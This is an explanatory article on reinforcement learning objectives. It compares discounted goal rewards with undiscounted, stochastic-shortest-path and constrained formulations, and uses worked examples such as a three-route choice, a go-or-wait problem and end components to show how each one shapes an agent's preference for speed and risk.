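# Does removing discounting remove the pressure to reach goals quickly? Undiscounted, shortest-path, average-reward and constrained objectives

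## Goals, discounting and the alternatives to it

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designer specifies the task through the reward. If the task is to reach a goal, such as leaving a maze or finding a correct answer, the simplest choice is to give a reward of one at the goal and zero before it. Most algorithms then discount that reward, counting it for slightly less with each step the agent takes to earn it. There are good mathematical reasons to discount, but it also gives the agent an incentive to hurry, and to take the riskier way when that way is quicker.

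A designer who dislikes the pressure that discounting creates to reach goals quickly can remove the discount, but the effect depends on the objective that replaces it. An undiscounted objective can still penalize delay, and one that does not can have other problems.

### The model and its terms

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto present this as a requirement that the state include everything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, if a low battery can strand a robot, the state must include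 the battery level.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. An agent that follows a policy receives a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, and the return adds them up into one number:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, the undiscounted case, where a reward counts the same whenever it comes. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in that state and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

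Values obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows (s′ below):

v(s) = E[R + γv(s′)]

For an optimal policy, the equation holds with the best available action in each state. Algorithms use it because it reduces a question about the whole future to a question about one step.

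Designers commonly reward an agent for reaching a goal in one of two ways. A goal reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A step cost, which some papers call an action penalty, is a negative reward for each step before the goal. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step before it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly with or without discounting.

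### Why a discounted goal reward favours speed

Take a policy that reaches the goal at step T with probability p and otherwise never reaches it. Under a discounted goal reward it earns γ^T when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its value is

pγ^T.

(The return as written above would give pγ^(T−1) because it doesn't discount the first reward. This rescales every policy's value by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.) Each extra step reduces a policy's value by the fraction 1 − γ. If two policies are equally likely to succeed, the shorter one has the higher value at every γ below 1. When the shorter policy is riskier, the discount factor determines how much more likely to succeed the longer one must be to match its value.

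The same formula follows from the Bellman equation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another as the best achievable value of a reward of 1 for arriving. That value is 1 at the target. Everywhere else it is γ times the expected value of the next state under the best action. Each step away from the target adds another factor of γ, so T steps away the factor is γ^T. At γ = 1 these factors all equal 1, and the value is the highest achievable probability of reaching the target, however long it takes. Maximising that probability is known as the reachability objective.

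When the time of arrival varies from one attempt to the next, the value becomes the average of γ^T over all attempts, with failures counting as zero. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, derive this for games with several agents, and it holds for one agent as well. (Since γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the average also favours gambles on the arrival time.)

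Adalat and colleagues also show that a discount alone does not create pressure to finish quickly. Suppose every episode (one complete attempt) lasts exactly H steps, and the agent collects its reward only at the end. Then every policy's value is γ^H times its chance of success, so the policy with the best chance has the highest value at any γ above 0. Speed starts to matter when the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, which is the common practice. In that case, if episodes last at most H steps and γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), every policy's discounted value is within ξ of its true success probability. For H = 500 and ξ = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.99998.

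The discount can also be treated as a random deadline, as in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009). At every step, something outside the agent's control ends the attempt with probability 1 − γ. The agent gets through T steps with probability γ^T, so if it would otherwise reach the goal at step T with probability p, its chance of arriving before the cut-off is pγ^T. The cut-off comes after about 100 steps on average with γ = 0.99, and after about 1,000 with γ = 0.999.

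Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish tasks with an inherent discount from tasks where the discount is artificial. An inherent discount describes a real feature of the world, such as engines failing, operators shutting robots down or money losing value, so haste is the right response. An artificial discount is part of the solution method. It keeps infinite sums finite, guarantees that the standard algorithms converge and reduces the noise in their estimates. Any hurry it produces is a side effect, so the case for removing it is much stronger. Removing it does have a drawback, because in Dewanto and Gallagher's test of a standard learning algorithm, higher discount factors slowed convergence, although lower ones led to worse policies.

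### Three routes to one goal

An agent must choose one of three routes from a start state to the same goal. The fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.90. The slow route takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability 0.99. The very slow route takes 500 steps and also succeeds with probability 0.99. The last step of each route leads either to the goal or to a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. A failed attempt therefore takes as long as a successful one.

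| Route | Steps | Chance of success | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.90 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| Slow | 50 | 0.99 | 0.599 | 0.942 | 0.985 |
| Very slow | 500 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.600 | 0.942 |

At γ = 0.99 the fast route easily has the highest discounted return, although it fails ten times as often as the other two. Its chance of success would have to drop to about 0.66 before the slow route matched it. So an agent with this discount factor would accept a one-in-three chance of permanent failure to save 40 steps. A value of 0.99 is not unusual, since Adalat and colleagues use it in some of their experiments.

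At γ = 0.999, the top two routes swap places. The fast and slow routes tie when 0.90γ^10 = 0.99γ^50, so γ^40 ≈ 0.909 and γ ≈ 0.9976. This value depends on the routes. If the fast route succeeded with probability 0.98 instead of 0.90, the tie would move up to about 0.9997, and a designer who chose 0.999 because it seemed safely close to 1 would still get the riskier route.

The very slow route overtakes the fast one only at about γ = 0.9998, and it never overtakes the slow one, which offers the same chance of success 450 steps sooner. As γ rises towards 1, the agent therefore stops being willing to trade safety for speed well before it stops preferring speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves more generally that, in tasks with a step limit, a policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 (a Blackwell optimal policy) first maximises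 the chance of success and then minimises the number of steps.

### Four objectives without the discount on the goal

Four replacements come up most often in the literature.

- An undiscounted goal reward keeps the payment of 1 at the goal and sets γ = 1, so that a policy's value is simply its chance of success. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent navigating towards such a reward has no incentive to reach the goal more quickly.
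- A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) asks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost before the goal, again with γ = 1. The usual theory, as in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026), assumes that at least one proper policy exists, meaning a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
- An average-reward objective maximises the gain, the long-run average reward per step. Discounting gives early steps more weight, whereas the average gives all times equal weight, a contrast that *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) draws.
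- A constrained MDP optimises one quantity while others must stay within limits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the standard form, in which the agent maximises expected return subject to a cap on expected cost. The costs stand for safety, and the designer may still discount both sums.

### Three things a designer might want

People have different objections to a discounted agent's hurry to reach its goal, and the three routes help distinguish them.

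A designer may want an agent with no preference for speed, one that values the slow and very slow routes equally because they differ only in length. No discount factor below 1 produces such an agent.

The designer may instead want caution, a readiness to give up time or reward for a lower chance of failure. A cautious agent takes the slow route over the fast one, but it may still care about speed. For example, an agent that picks the quickest route among those with at least a 0.95 chance of success is cautious, yet it prefers 50 steps to 500. An agent can also be indifferent to speed without being cautious. Suppose the reward for arriving by the fast route is 1.2 rather than 1. With γ = 1, that route is worth 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08 against 0.99 for the others, so the agent takes the larger risk of failure even without discounting.

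The third possible demand is that the agent be guaranteed to reach the goal. None of the three routes meets this demand, because each has at least a 1% chance of permanent failure, and changing the objective cannot create a policy that the model does not contain. Where a policy does guarantee arrival, the guarantee does not limit how long the agent takes.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses a small calculation to show how independent attitudes to time and to risk can be. An agent starts in the corner of a grid and commits to one of six target cells, which are between two and twelve moves away. A target four moves away gives a reward of 70 or nothing with equal odds, one eight moves away gives a certain 20, and the farthest gives 40 or 30. With γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the target that gives 70 or nothing. If the criterion gives extra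 weight to bad outcomes, the best choice is a target farther away, and with enough extra weight it is the certain 20.

Moghimi and colleagues then replaced the constant discount factor with hyperbolic discounting, which penalises early delays heavily and later ones hardly at all. The agent that maximises expected reward moved to a nearer target, while both risk-averse agents moved to farther ones. Each combination of the three attitudes to risk and two kinds of discounting had a different best target. They chose the payoffs so that near targets would not also be the safe ones, so the example proves that attitudes to time and to risk can favour different targets, but not how often they do. This still matters for dropping the discount, because it means that changing how an agent weighs time does not have a fixed effect on how much risk it takes.

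### Where the evidence comes from

The three-route model is small enough to find the best policy under a given objective exactly, with arithmetic alone. But an objective only defines which policy is best, and training may never find that policy.

Theorems on learnability establish whether any algorithm can get close to the best policy from experience, and how much experience it needs. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, and the bounds concern the number of queries. Such results cover every MDP that meets their assumptions, including the hardest ones, so a practical task may be easier than the theorem suggests.

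*GEM* (2025), which introduces a collection of training environments for language-model agents, reports an experiment on the discount factor, γ. The experimenters trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Smaller values of γ led to fewer guesses, and the count approached the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. The pressure towards speed in the discounting formula therefore also appears in a trained language model. However, the quickest strategy in this game is also a reliable one, so the experiment does not show whether the same model would have accepted a greater risk of failure to finish sooner.

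## Undiscounted goal rewards: ties and endless postponement

With a goal reward and γ = 1, an attempt returns 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its chance of success. In the three-route example, the fast route is now worth 0.90, and the slow and very slow routes are worth 0.99 each. The agent no longer accepts ten times the risk of failure to save 40 steps, which is what the designer wanted. But the slow and very slow routes tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer 50 steps to 500.

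The agent is indifferent to time only between options that are exactly equally likely to succeed. A fourth route that took a million steps and succeeded with probability 0.9901 would be the only optimal choice, because without discounting no delay can offset even the smallest gain in the chance of reaching the goal.

### A robot that never gets faster

An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a designer who gives a maze-running robot a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. After learning for a while, the robot shows no improvement in escaping. Sutton and Barto ask the reader what is going wrong, and whether the designer has told the robot what to achieve.

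The robot probably already has a perfect score. If a run ends only when the robot gets out, and the maze has no traps, then even a robot that wanders at random eventually escapes. Every run returns 1 from the start, however long it takes, so the robot cannot increase its return by escaping faster, even though the designer wanted a quick escape.

A robot starts at the walled end of a corridor, ten steps from the exit. Walking straight there takes 10 steps, while moving left or right at random takes 100 on average. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, both strategies have an expected return of 1 without discounting. With γ = 0.99, their expected returns are about 0.90 and 0.46, so the robot has a reason to learn the direct route.

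### Go or wait

In the maze, indifference only delays the robot. In an even smaller example, it can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. There are two states, a start and a goal. At the start, the agent can choose "go", which takes it to the goal, or "wait", which leaves it where it is.

The start has a value of 1 because the agent can go, so "go" is worth 1. "Wait" is also worth 1, because it leads back to the start. Both values are correct, since an agent that waits a thousand times and then goes still scores 1. The usual way to turn action values into a policy is to act greedily, taking an action with the highest value in each state. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may choose "wait". If it does so every time, the agent waits forever and scores 0.

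No single wait is a mistake, because the value of waiting assumes the agent can still go to the goal afterwards, but this policy never goes. Any discounting removes the problem. At γ = 0.9999, waiting once and then going is worth 0.9999 times as much as going now, so the greedy agent goes now.

Randomness can also prevent endless postponement. An agent that goes to the goal with probability 1/2 at each step arrives with probability 1, after two steps on average. If the probability is 0.001 at each step, the agent still arrives with probability 1, but after about 1,000 steps on average. Arrival is no longer certain if the probability of going shrinks too fast. If it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent has an even chance of never going, although it might go at any step.

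### One equation, many solutions

The Bellman equation for this problem is simplest if the goal has a fixed value of 1 and every other state takes the highest expected value of the next state. For the start, this gives

v = max(1, v).

The correct value, 1, solves the equation, but so does any larger number. Since v is a probability, we can rule out numbers above 1. But if "go" succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, the equation becomes v = max(0.9, v), and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. No policy can achieve a value of 0.95, but 0.95 solves the equation because waiting is then also valued at 0.95. With a discount, the equation becomes v = max(0.9, γv), and its only solution is 0.9.

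Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that giving every state a value of 1 always solves the undiscounted equation, even at dead ends, because their values depend only on themselves. The true probabilities of reaching the goal are the smallest solution.

An algorithm's initial guesses can therefore determine its answer. Value iteration starts with a guess for each state's value and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. As *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) explains, it converges to the smallest solution if all the guesses (apart from the goal's fixed value) start at 0. In the example, the start state's value goes from 0 to 0.9 and stays there, but if it begins at 1, it stays at 1.

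The correct starting point does not determine which policy to choose. For an agent that always waits, the Bellman equation is v = v, so a value of 1 satisfies it even though the policy's true value is 0.

### End components and how to collapse them

The cause of both problems is the end component, a set of states in which an agent can choose to remain forever. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, define it as a set of states and actions that the agent never has to leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. In the go-or-wait example, it consists of the start and the action "wait". Two rooms with a door between them can also form one, since the agent can walk back and forth forever. Unlike a dead end, an end component may have a way out to the goal. (Shortest path problems have a similar difficulty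 when a cycle costs nothing.)

Brázdil and colleagues warn that end components can make a learning algorithm converge to wrong values. Their own algorithm keeps an upper bound on each action's value, starting at 1, and tries the action with the highest bound. On its own, this rule would make the algorithm keep waiting in the version of go-or-wait where "go" succeeds with probability 0.9. The bound for "go" would fall to 0.9, but the bound for "wait" would stay at 1 because it depends on itself. The algorithm therefore also detects end components as it runs.

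These problems disappear if the only end components are final states, such as the goal and the dead ends. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that the agent then reaches a final state with probability 1 whatever it does, that the Bellman equation has one solution, and that every greedy policy is optimal, however it breaks ties. The three-route example is of this kind because every route ends within 500 steps. The tie between the slow and very slow routes can therefore delay the agent but not reduce its chance of success.

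For other models, the standard fix is to collapse each end component into one state, which does not change the best chance of success. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that all states in an end component have the same best chance of reaching the goal, because the agent can get from any of them to any other with certainty. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a procedure that first turns the states from which success is impossible or certain into final states. The procedure then replaces each remaining maximal end component (one not contained in a larger one) with a single state that has all of its exits.

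For example, suppose two connected rooms each have an exit, and the exits lead to the goal with probability 0.9 and 0.8. Merging the rooms gives one state with two actions, worth 0.9 and 0.8. Walking between the rooms is no longer an action, so the Bellman equation has only one solution, 0.9. In go-or-wait, the same procedure removes "wait".

A policy for the original model still has to get the agent to the chosen exit. Chatterjee and colleagues' method for checking a claimed chance of success tests this by requiring every state with a positive value to have a finite distance to the goal, counting only actions that do not lower the expected value. The false value of 0.95 in the go-or-wait example fails this test. "Go" lowers the expected value to 0.9, so it doesn't count, and "wait" counts but never brings the agent closer to the goal, so the distance is infinite.

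End components are common enough to matter. Chang and Bansal had to collapse them in three of their nine benchmark models. To collapse them, a designer needs to know which transitions are possible, and a learning agent may have to discover these first. Collapsing guarantees the best possible chance of reaching the goal, but the agent is still as indifferent to time as before and may take the very slow route.

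### When a later stop is always better

An undiscounted agent can also gain by delaying. Suppose it can stop at any step n, and stopping leads to the goal with probability 1 − 1/n and to a dead end otherwise. For example, a robot might keep checking its equipment before setting off. Stopping at step 10 succeeds with probability 0.9, and stopping at step 100 succeeds with probability 0.99. Waiting one more step always adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the chance of success, so for every policy that stops at a fixed step, one that stops later is better. An agent that always waits for the improvement never stops, so it never reaches the goal and scores 0.

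This problem has no optimal policy, which is possible because the state has to include the step number, making the number of states infinite. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy for reaching a goal. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, observe that in an infinite MDP, policies can have chances of success arbitrarily close to 1 without any policy reaching 1. A designer can still ask for a policy within some margin of the best. In this example, stopping at step 100 or later is within 0.01.

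Discounting gives the problem a solution. If stopping at step n is worth γⁿ(1 − 1/n), the best step is close to 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.999 that is step 32, where the success probability is about 0.97, and for γ = 0.9999 it is around step 100. The best step keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, so there is no Blackwell optimal policy either. A deadline also gives the problem a solution, but the agent then waits until the last allowed step.

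### The procrastination paradox

A similar puzzle comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it does not need to act now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

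Indifference to timing is not enough to cause this failure. In go-or-wait, the agent's values are correct because it can still reach the goal after waiting. The agent with the button reaches a false conclusion about what it will do because it assumes that whatever its future self proves is true.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent without this self-trust. Its default action is to press the button, and it does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If it reasons within ordinary set theory, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from proving that its own reasoning is free of contradictions. It therefore cannot rely on its future self's proofs or show that waiting is safe, so it presses the button, even though it is still indifferent to when it presses it.

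Removing self-trust also prevents the agent from justifying obviously safe changes to its own code, a problem Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle. Simply adding the missing trust makes the agent's logic inconsistent. An alternative is an endless chain of logical theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem that such theories have only nonstandard models if they include the standard axioms of arithmetic. These models contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones, so "the button gets pressed at some step" can be true in them even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

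Fallenstein and Soares's most promising partial solution limits the trust to claims that could be refuted in a finite time, such as the claim that the agent causes no disaster before a given date. This excludes "the button will eventually get pressed", which could not be refuted by any finite wait. To compare whole futures using only refutable claims, the solution relies on discounted utility, which makes everything after a late enough date almost irrelevant.

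One objection is that the paradox requires an endless future. If there were a last chance to press the button, the agent could not leave it to a later self, so it would press the button then if it had not already. Fallenstein and Soares also concede that formal proof is an unrealistic model of how an agent reasons about the world, but they note that a system based on probabilities runs into almost the same paradox. Go-or-wait is more relevant to agents trained by trial and error, because it requires only a tie and no reasoning about future selves.

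### What decides a tie in practice

When two options tie, such as two routes or a short and a long answer from a language model, a real agent has to choose one. Its choice often depends on details that the designer set for other reasons.

- Initial values matter because a learning algorithm starts from guesses. *Multi-armed Bandits*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the trick of setting them far too high, so that disappointing results make the agent try every action. In go-or-wait this can backfire. If the estimates for both actions start at 5, trying "go" lowers its estimate towards 1. But an algorithm that values "wait" by the highest estimate in the next state keeps it at 5, and the agent waits forever. If both start at 0, the first success puts "go" ahead.

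- Action order decides the matter if the program takes the first of several equally good actions. An agent with "wait" at the top of its list then never goes. The basic algorithm in *Multi-armed Bandits* breaks ties at random instead.

- Exploration noise, the random actions that an agent takes in order to learn, can hide the problem. If the agent acts at random on one step in ten, it picks "go" on at least one step in twenty and arrives within about 20 steps on average. When the designer switches the noise off after training, it may wait forever. Noise can also make speed matter again. If every step of a route carries a 0.01% risk of a fatal slip, the slow route's chance of success falls to 0.985 and the very slow route's to 0.942. These are the same values as under a discount factor of 0.9999.

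- Function approximation means that the agent estimates values with a model such as a neural network. Two routes with a true value of 0.99 will usually get slightly different estimates, and the agent follows the error. Short routes may also have a head start in training. In the simplest version of Chang and Bansal's algorithm, which uses a table instead of a network, a corrected value moves back only one state per episode.

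- Time limits break some ties and leave others. A limit of 100 steps reduces the very slow route's chance of success to 0, but with a limit of 500 it ties with the slow route again. In go-or-wait, an agent that can see the clock has a reason to go at the last permitted step, but not before.

Indifference to timing therefore allows slow, safe conduct but doesn't produce it. Suppose the very slow route takes 500 steps because the agent stops to let people inspect its work, and that these inspections don't affect its chance of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.999, choosing this route over the slow one would reduce the agent's expected return by more than a third. At γ = 1, the two routes have the same expected return, so the agent has no reason either to avoid the inspections or to accept them. A tiny bonus for each inspection would make it choose the very slow route, while a penalty of one millionth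 per step would make it skip the inspections, because the slow route's return would then be 0.00045 higher.

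## Stochastic shortest paths: step costs bring back the preference for speed

A designer can stop an undiscounted agent from postponing forever by assigning a cost to every step. Stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs) are the general form of this idea. In an SSP, the agent minimises its expected total cost before reaching the goal. Reaching the goal earns no reward and matters only because it ends the step costs.

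Speed was the explicit objective of the first stochastic shortest path problem. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) traces the problem to a 1962 paper on pursuit by Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

The three-route example does not fit the usual theory because every route can lead to a dead end, so no policy is proper (certain to reach the goal from every state). If a failed attempt instead returns the agent to the start, an agent that keeps taking the same route is certain to reach the goal eventually. This takes an average of 10/0.90 ≈ 11.1 steps by the fast route, 50.5 by the slow route and 505 by the very slow one.

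### Two assumptions and what follows from them

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis make two main assumptions:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy (one that may never reach the goal from some state) has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

On a road map without randomness, this means that every place has a path to the destination and every loop has a positive length. If every step before the goal has a positive cost, the second assumption holds automatically, because an agent that might never arrive might also accumulate cost forever. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) adopts both assumptions as standard for robots.

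With J(s) for the lowest expected cost from state s, the Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min over actions of [cost of the action + expected J(next state)].

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use the two assumptions to prove that this equation has exactly one solution, that some proper policy is optimal, and that value iteration converges from any initial guess. For finitely many actions, the argument is as follows.

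1. Fix a proper policy and guess a cost for every state. Updating the guess t times gives the expected cost of following the policy for t steps and then paying the guessed cost of wherever the agent has ended up. The chance that the agent is still travelling shrinks to zero, so the guess stops mattering. The updates converge to the policy's true cost, which is the only solution of that policy's own equation.

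2. Now take any policy, and suppose that some guess does not rise in any state when updated. Further updates cannot raise it either, so the policy's expected cost over t steps stays below a fixed bound, however large t is. An improper policy would break the bound from some state, by the second assumption. The policy must therefore be proper.

3. Suppose that J and J′ both solve the Bellman equation. A policy that takes the minimising actions for J leaves J unchanged, so it is proper by step 2 and J is its true cost by step 1. The same holds for J′ and its own policy. Updating J with the policy for J′ cannot lower J, because J already uses the cheapest action everywhere, and repeated updates converge to J′. So J is at most J′. The same argument with the two exchanged shows that they are equal.

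4. To find a solution, start with a proper policy, compute its costs, and switch to the action that looks cheapest in each state. The old costs do not rise under the new policy's update, so the new policy is also proper, and it costs no more from any state. There are finitely many policies, so the improvements end at one whose costs solve the Bellman equation. This procedure is policy iteration.

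5. For value iteration, enclose the initial guess between a higher one whose updates only fall and a lower one whose updates only rise. Both converge to the only solution, and the guess between them has to follow.

Free waiting breaks the argument at step 2. In go-or-wait, waiting leaves every guess unchanged, although a policy that always waits is improper.

The result is slightly weaker than the discounted one. With a discount, each update shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least the factor γ. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an undiscounted example where this fails. The agent can wait at a cost of 1 or go to the goal at a cost of 2, so J = min(1 + J, 2). From a guess of −100, value iteration raises the guess by 1 per update and needs 102 updates to reach the correct value of 2. Hansen (2012) shows in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that starting from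 the costs of a proper policy avoids part of the difficulty, because every greedy policy that value iteration then produces is also proper.

### A cost of one per step

If every step costs 1, the total cost is the number of steps, so the agent minimises its expected arrival time. When it can retry after a failure, it chooses the fast route, which takes 11.1 steps on average, compared with 50.5 and 505 for the other two. The fast route still fails ten times as often per attempt, but a failure now only adds the time needed to try again.

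A step cost of 1 lowers the return by 1 for every extra step, whether early or late, whereas discounting penalizes a delay less the later it occurs. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, arriving at step 50 instead of step 10 lowers the discounted return by 0.30, while arriving at step 540 instead of step 500 lowers it by only 0.002. With the step cost and no discounting, either delay lowers the return by 40.

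Step costs and discounting can also lead to different choices when arrival times are uncertain. Compare a journey that always takes 50 steps with one that takes 10 or 100 with equal odds. The uncertain journey averages 55 steps, so an agent with a constant step cost prefers the certain one. At γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.635 on average with the uncertain journey and 0.605 with the certain one, so a discounted agent prefers the uncertain one.

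The difference between discounting and a step cost shrinks as γ approaches 1, because γ^T is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)T when γ is close to 1. With γ close enough to 1, a discounted agent choosing among policies that are certain to reach the goal therefore also picks one with the shortest expected time. Replacing the discount with a step cost keeps this preference.

A smaller step cost doesn't remove the preference for speed either when time is the only cost. At 0.001 per step, the three routes have total costs of 0.0111, 0.0505 and 0.505, in the same order as before. The size of the step cost matters only when the agent can trade time against another cost.

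### Discounted problems in undiscounted form

An SSP can reproduce discounting exactly without a discount factor. Hansen describes a well-known conversion that builds the random deadline into the transitions. It multiplies all the transition probabilities by γ and makes every action lead to an artificial final state with the remaining probability, 1 − γ.

The theory of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis permits negative costs, so a goal reward of 1 becomes a cost of −1. The original three-route example fits this form, even with its dead ends, because every attempt eventually reaches the artificial final state. Each route's expected cost is the negative of its discounted value, so at γ = 0.99 the agent again takes the fast route. Setting γ = 1 therefore does not guarantee any particular behaviour unless the designer also checks what ends an attempt.

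*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* describes SSPs as strictly more general than discounted problems because of this conversion. In *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Guillot and Stauffer (2017) also count problems with a fixed number of steps as special cases of SSPs.

When the agent incurs costs instead of earning a goal reward, discounting can have the opposite effect and discourage it from reaching the goal. Hansen points out that under discounting, a policy that cycles forever has a finite cost, which may be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step and going to the goal costs 20. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent never goes. Without discounting, waiting forever has infinite cost, so the agent goes at once.

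### The pressure follows whatever the designer charges for

A designer might define the step cost as energy, wear or failed attempts instead of time, and the agent then minimises that quantity. Suppose an attempt uses 30 units of energy on the fast route, 25 on the slow route and 10 on the very slow one. The table gives the expected totals until arrival, including retries.

| Route | Steps | Energy | Failed attempts |
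|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 11.1 | 33.3 | 0.111 |
| Slow | 50.5 | 25.3 | 0.010 |
| Very slow | 505 | 10.1 | 0.010 |

An agent penalized for each step takes the fast route, and one penalized for energy use takes the very slow route. An agent penalized only for failures is indifferent between the slow and very slow routes, as the agent with an undiscounted goal reward was.

Many realistic costs grow with time, which restores the preference for speed. If the robot's electronics draw an extra 0.1 units of energy per step, the totals become 34.4, 30.3 and 60.6, and the slow route now uses the least energy. The standby power acts as a step cost even though the designer never mentioned time.

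A cost of 1 per step can also be combined with a repair bill for each failure. The slow route then has a lower total cost than the fast one when the bill exceeds 390. A bill that large makes the agent cautious, but no bill makes it prefer the very slow route to the slow one, because the two fail equally often.

### When waiting is free, never arriving can be optimal

Suppose a robot can wait in its dock without wear, but leaving for the goal causes 5 units of wear. If the designer counts only wear as a cost and gives no reward for arriving, the unique best policy is to stay in the dock forever, for a total cost of 0 instead of 5. This same endless postponement earned the lowest possible score in go-or-wait.

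Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse this kind of example with a cost a for waiting and b for leaving. The Bellman equation is

J = min(a + J, b).

If the waiting cost a is positive, the only solution is b and the agent should leave. If a is 0, every number up to b is a solution, and the one value iteration reaches depends on its starting value. For the robot, with b = 5, value iteration stays at 0 if it starts at 0, stays at 3 if it starts at 3, and falls to 5 if it starts at 8. The value 3 is not the cost of leaving at once or of always waiting. If a is negative, each wait lowers the agent's total cost, which falls without limit as the agent keeps waiting.

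The cause is a zero-cost cycle, a loop that the agent can repeat forever without adding to its total cost. The loop may involve many states, as when a robot patrols a corridor and no step has a cost. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, objects that such loops may be unrealistic, since actions usually cost the user something, such as time. That is often true, but a designer who removed the discount to avoid hurry may have deliberately given waiting zero cost. Adding a cost for the user's time would give the agent a reason to hurry again.

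### Adding a tiny step cost and letting it shrink

The standard repair adds a small cost δ to every step before the goal. A policy's new cost, as Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, writes it, is

original cost + δ × expected number of steps.

For the robot, leaving at once costs 5 + δ, and leaving after waiting n steps costs 5 + (n + 1)δ. Staying forever has infinite cost, however small δ is. Both assumptions now hold, so the Bellman equation has one solution, 5 + δ, and the robot leaves at once.

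Bertsekas and Yu prove that if a proper policy exists and the original optimal cost is finite, the optimal cost with δ added to each step approaches the cost of the best proper policy as δ shrinks to 0. If there are finitely many actions, any small enough δ gives a policy that is the best proper one for the original costs, so the designer doesn't have to keep solving the problem with smaller and smaller δ.

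How small δ must be depends on the other costs. If the three-route agent incurs a cost of 1 for each failure and can wait at the start for free, its lowest-cost plan is to wait forever. With a step cost δ, the slow route is best for δ below 1/390, or about 0.0026, and the fast route is best above that. The very slow route is never best, because its cost is about 455δ higher than the slow route's.

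The repair therefore makes the agent minimise the original cost first, then break ties between proper policies by minimising the expected number of steps. A Blackwell optimal policy in a task with a step limit likewise puts success first and speed second. The repair suits a designer who wants to prevent endless delay without sacrificing safety for speed, but not one who wants the agent to be indifferent to time.

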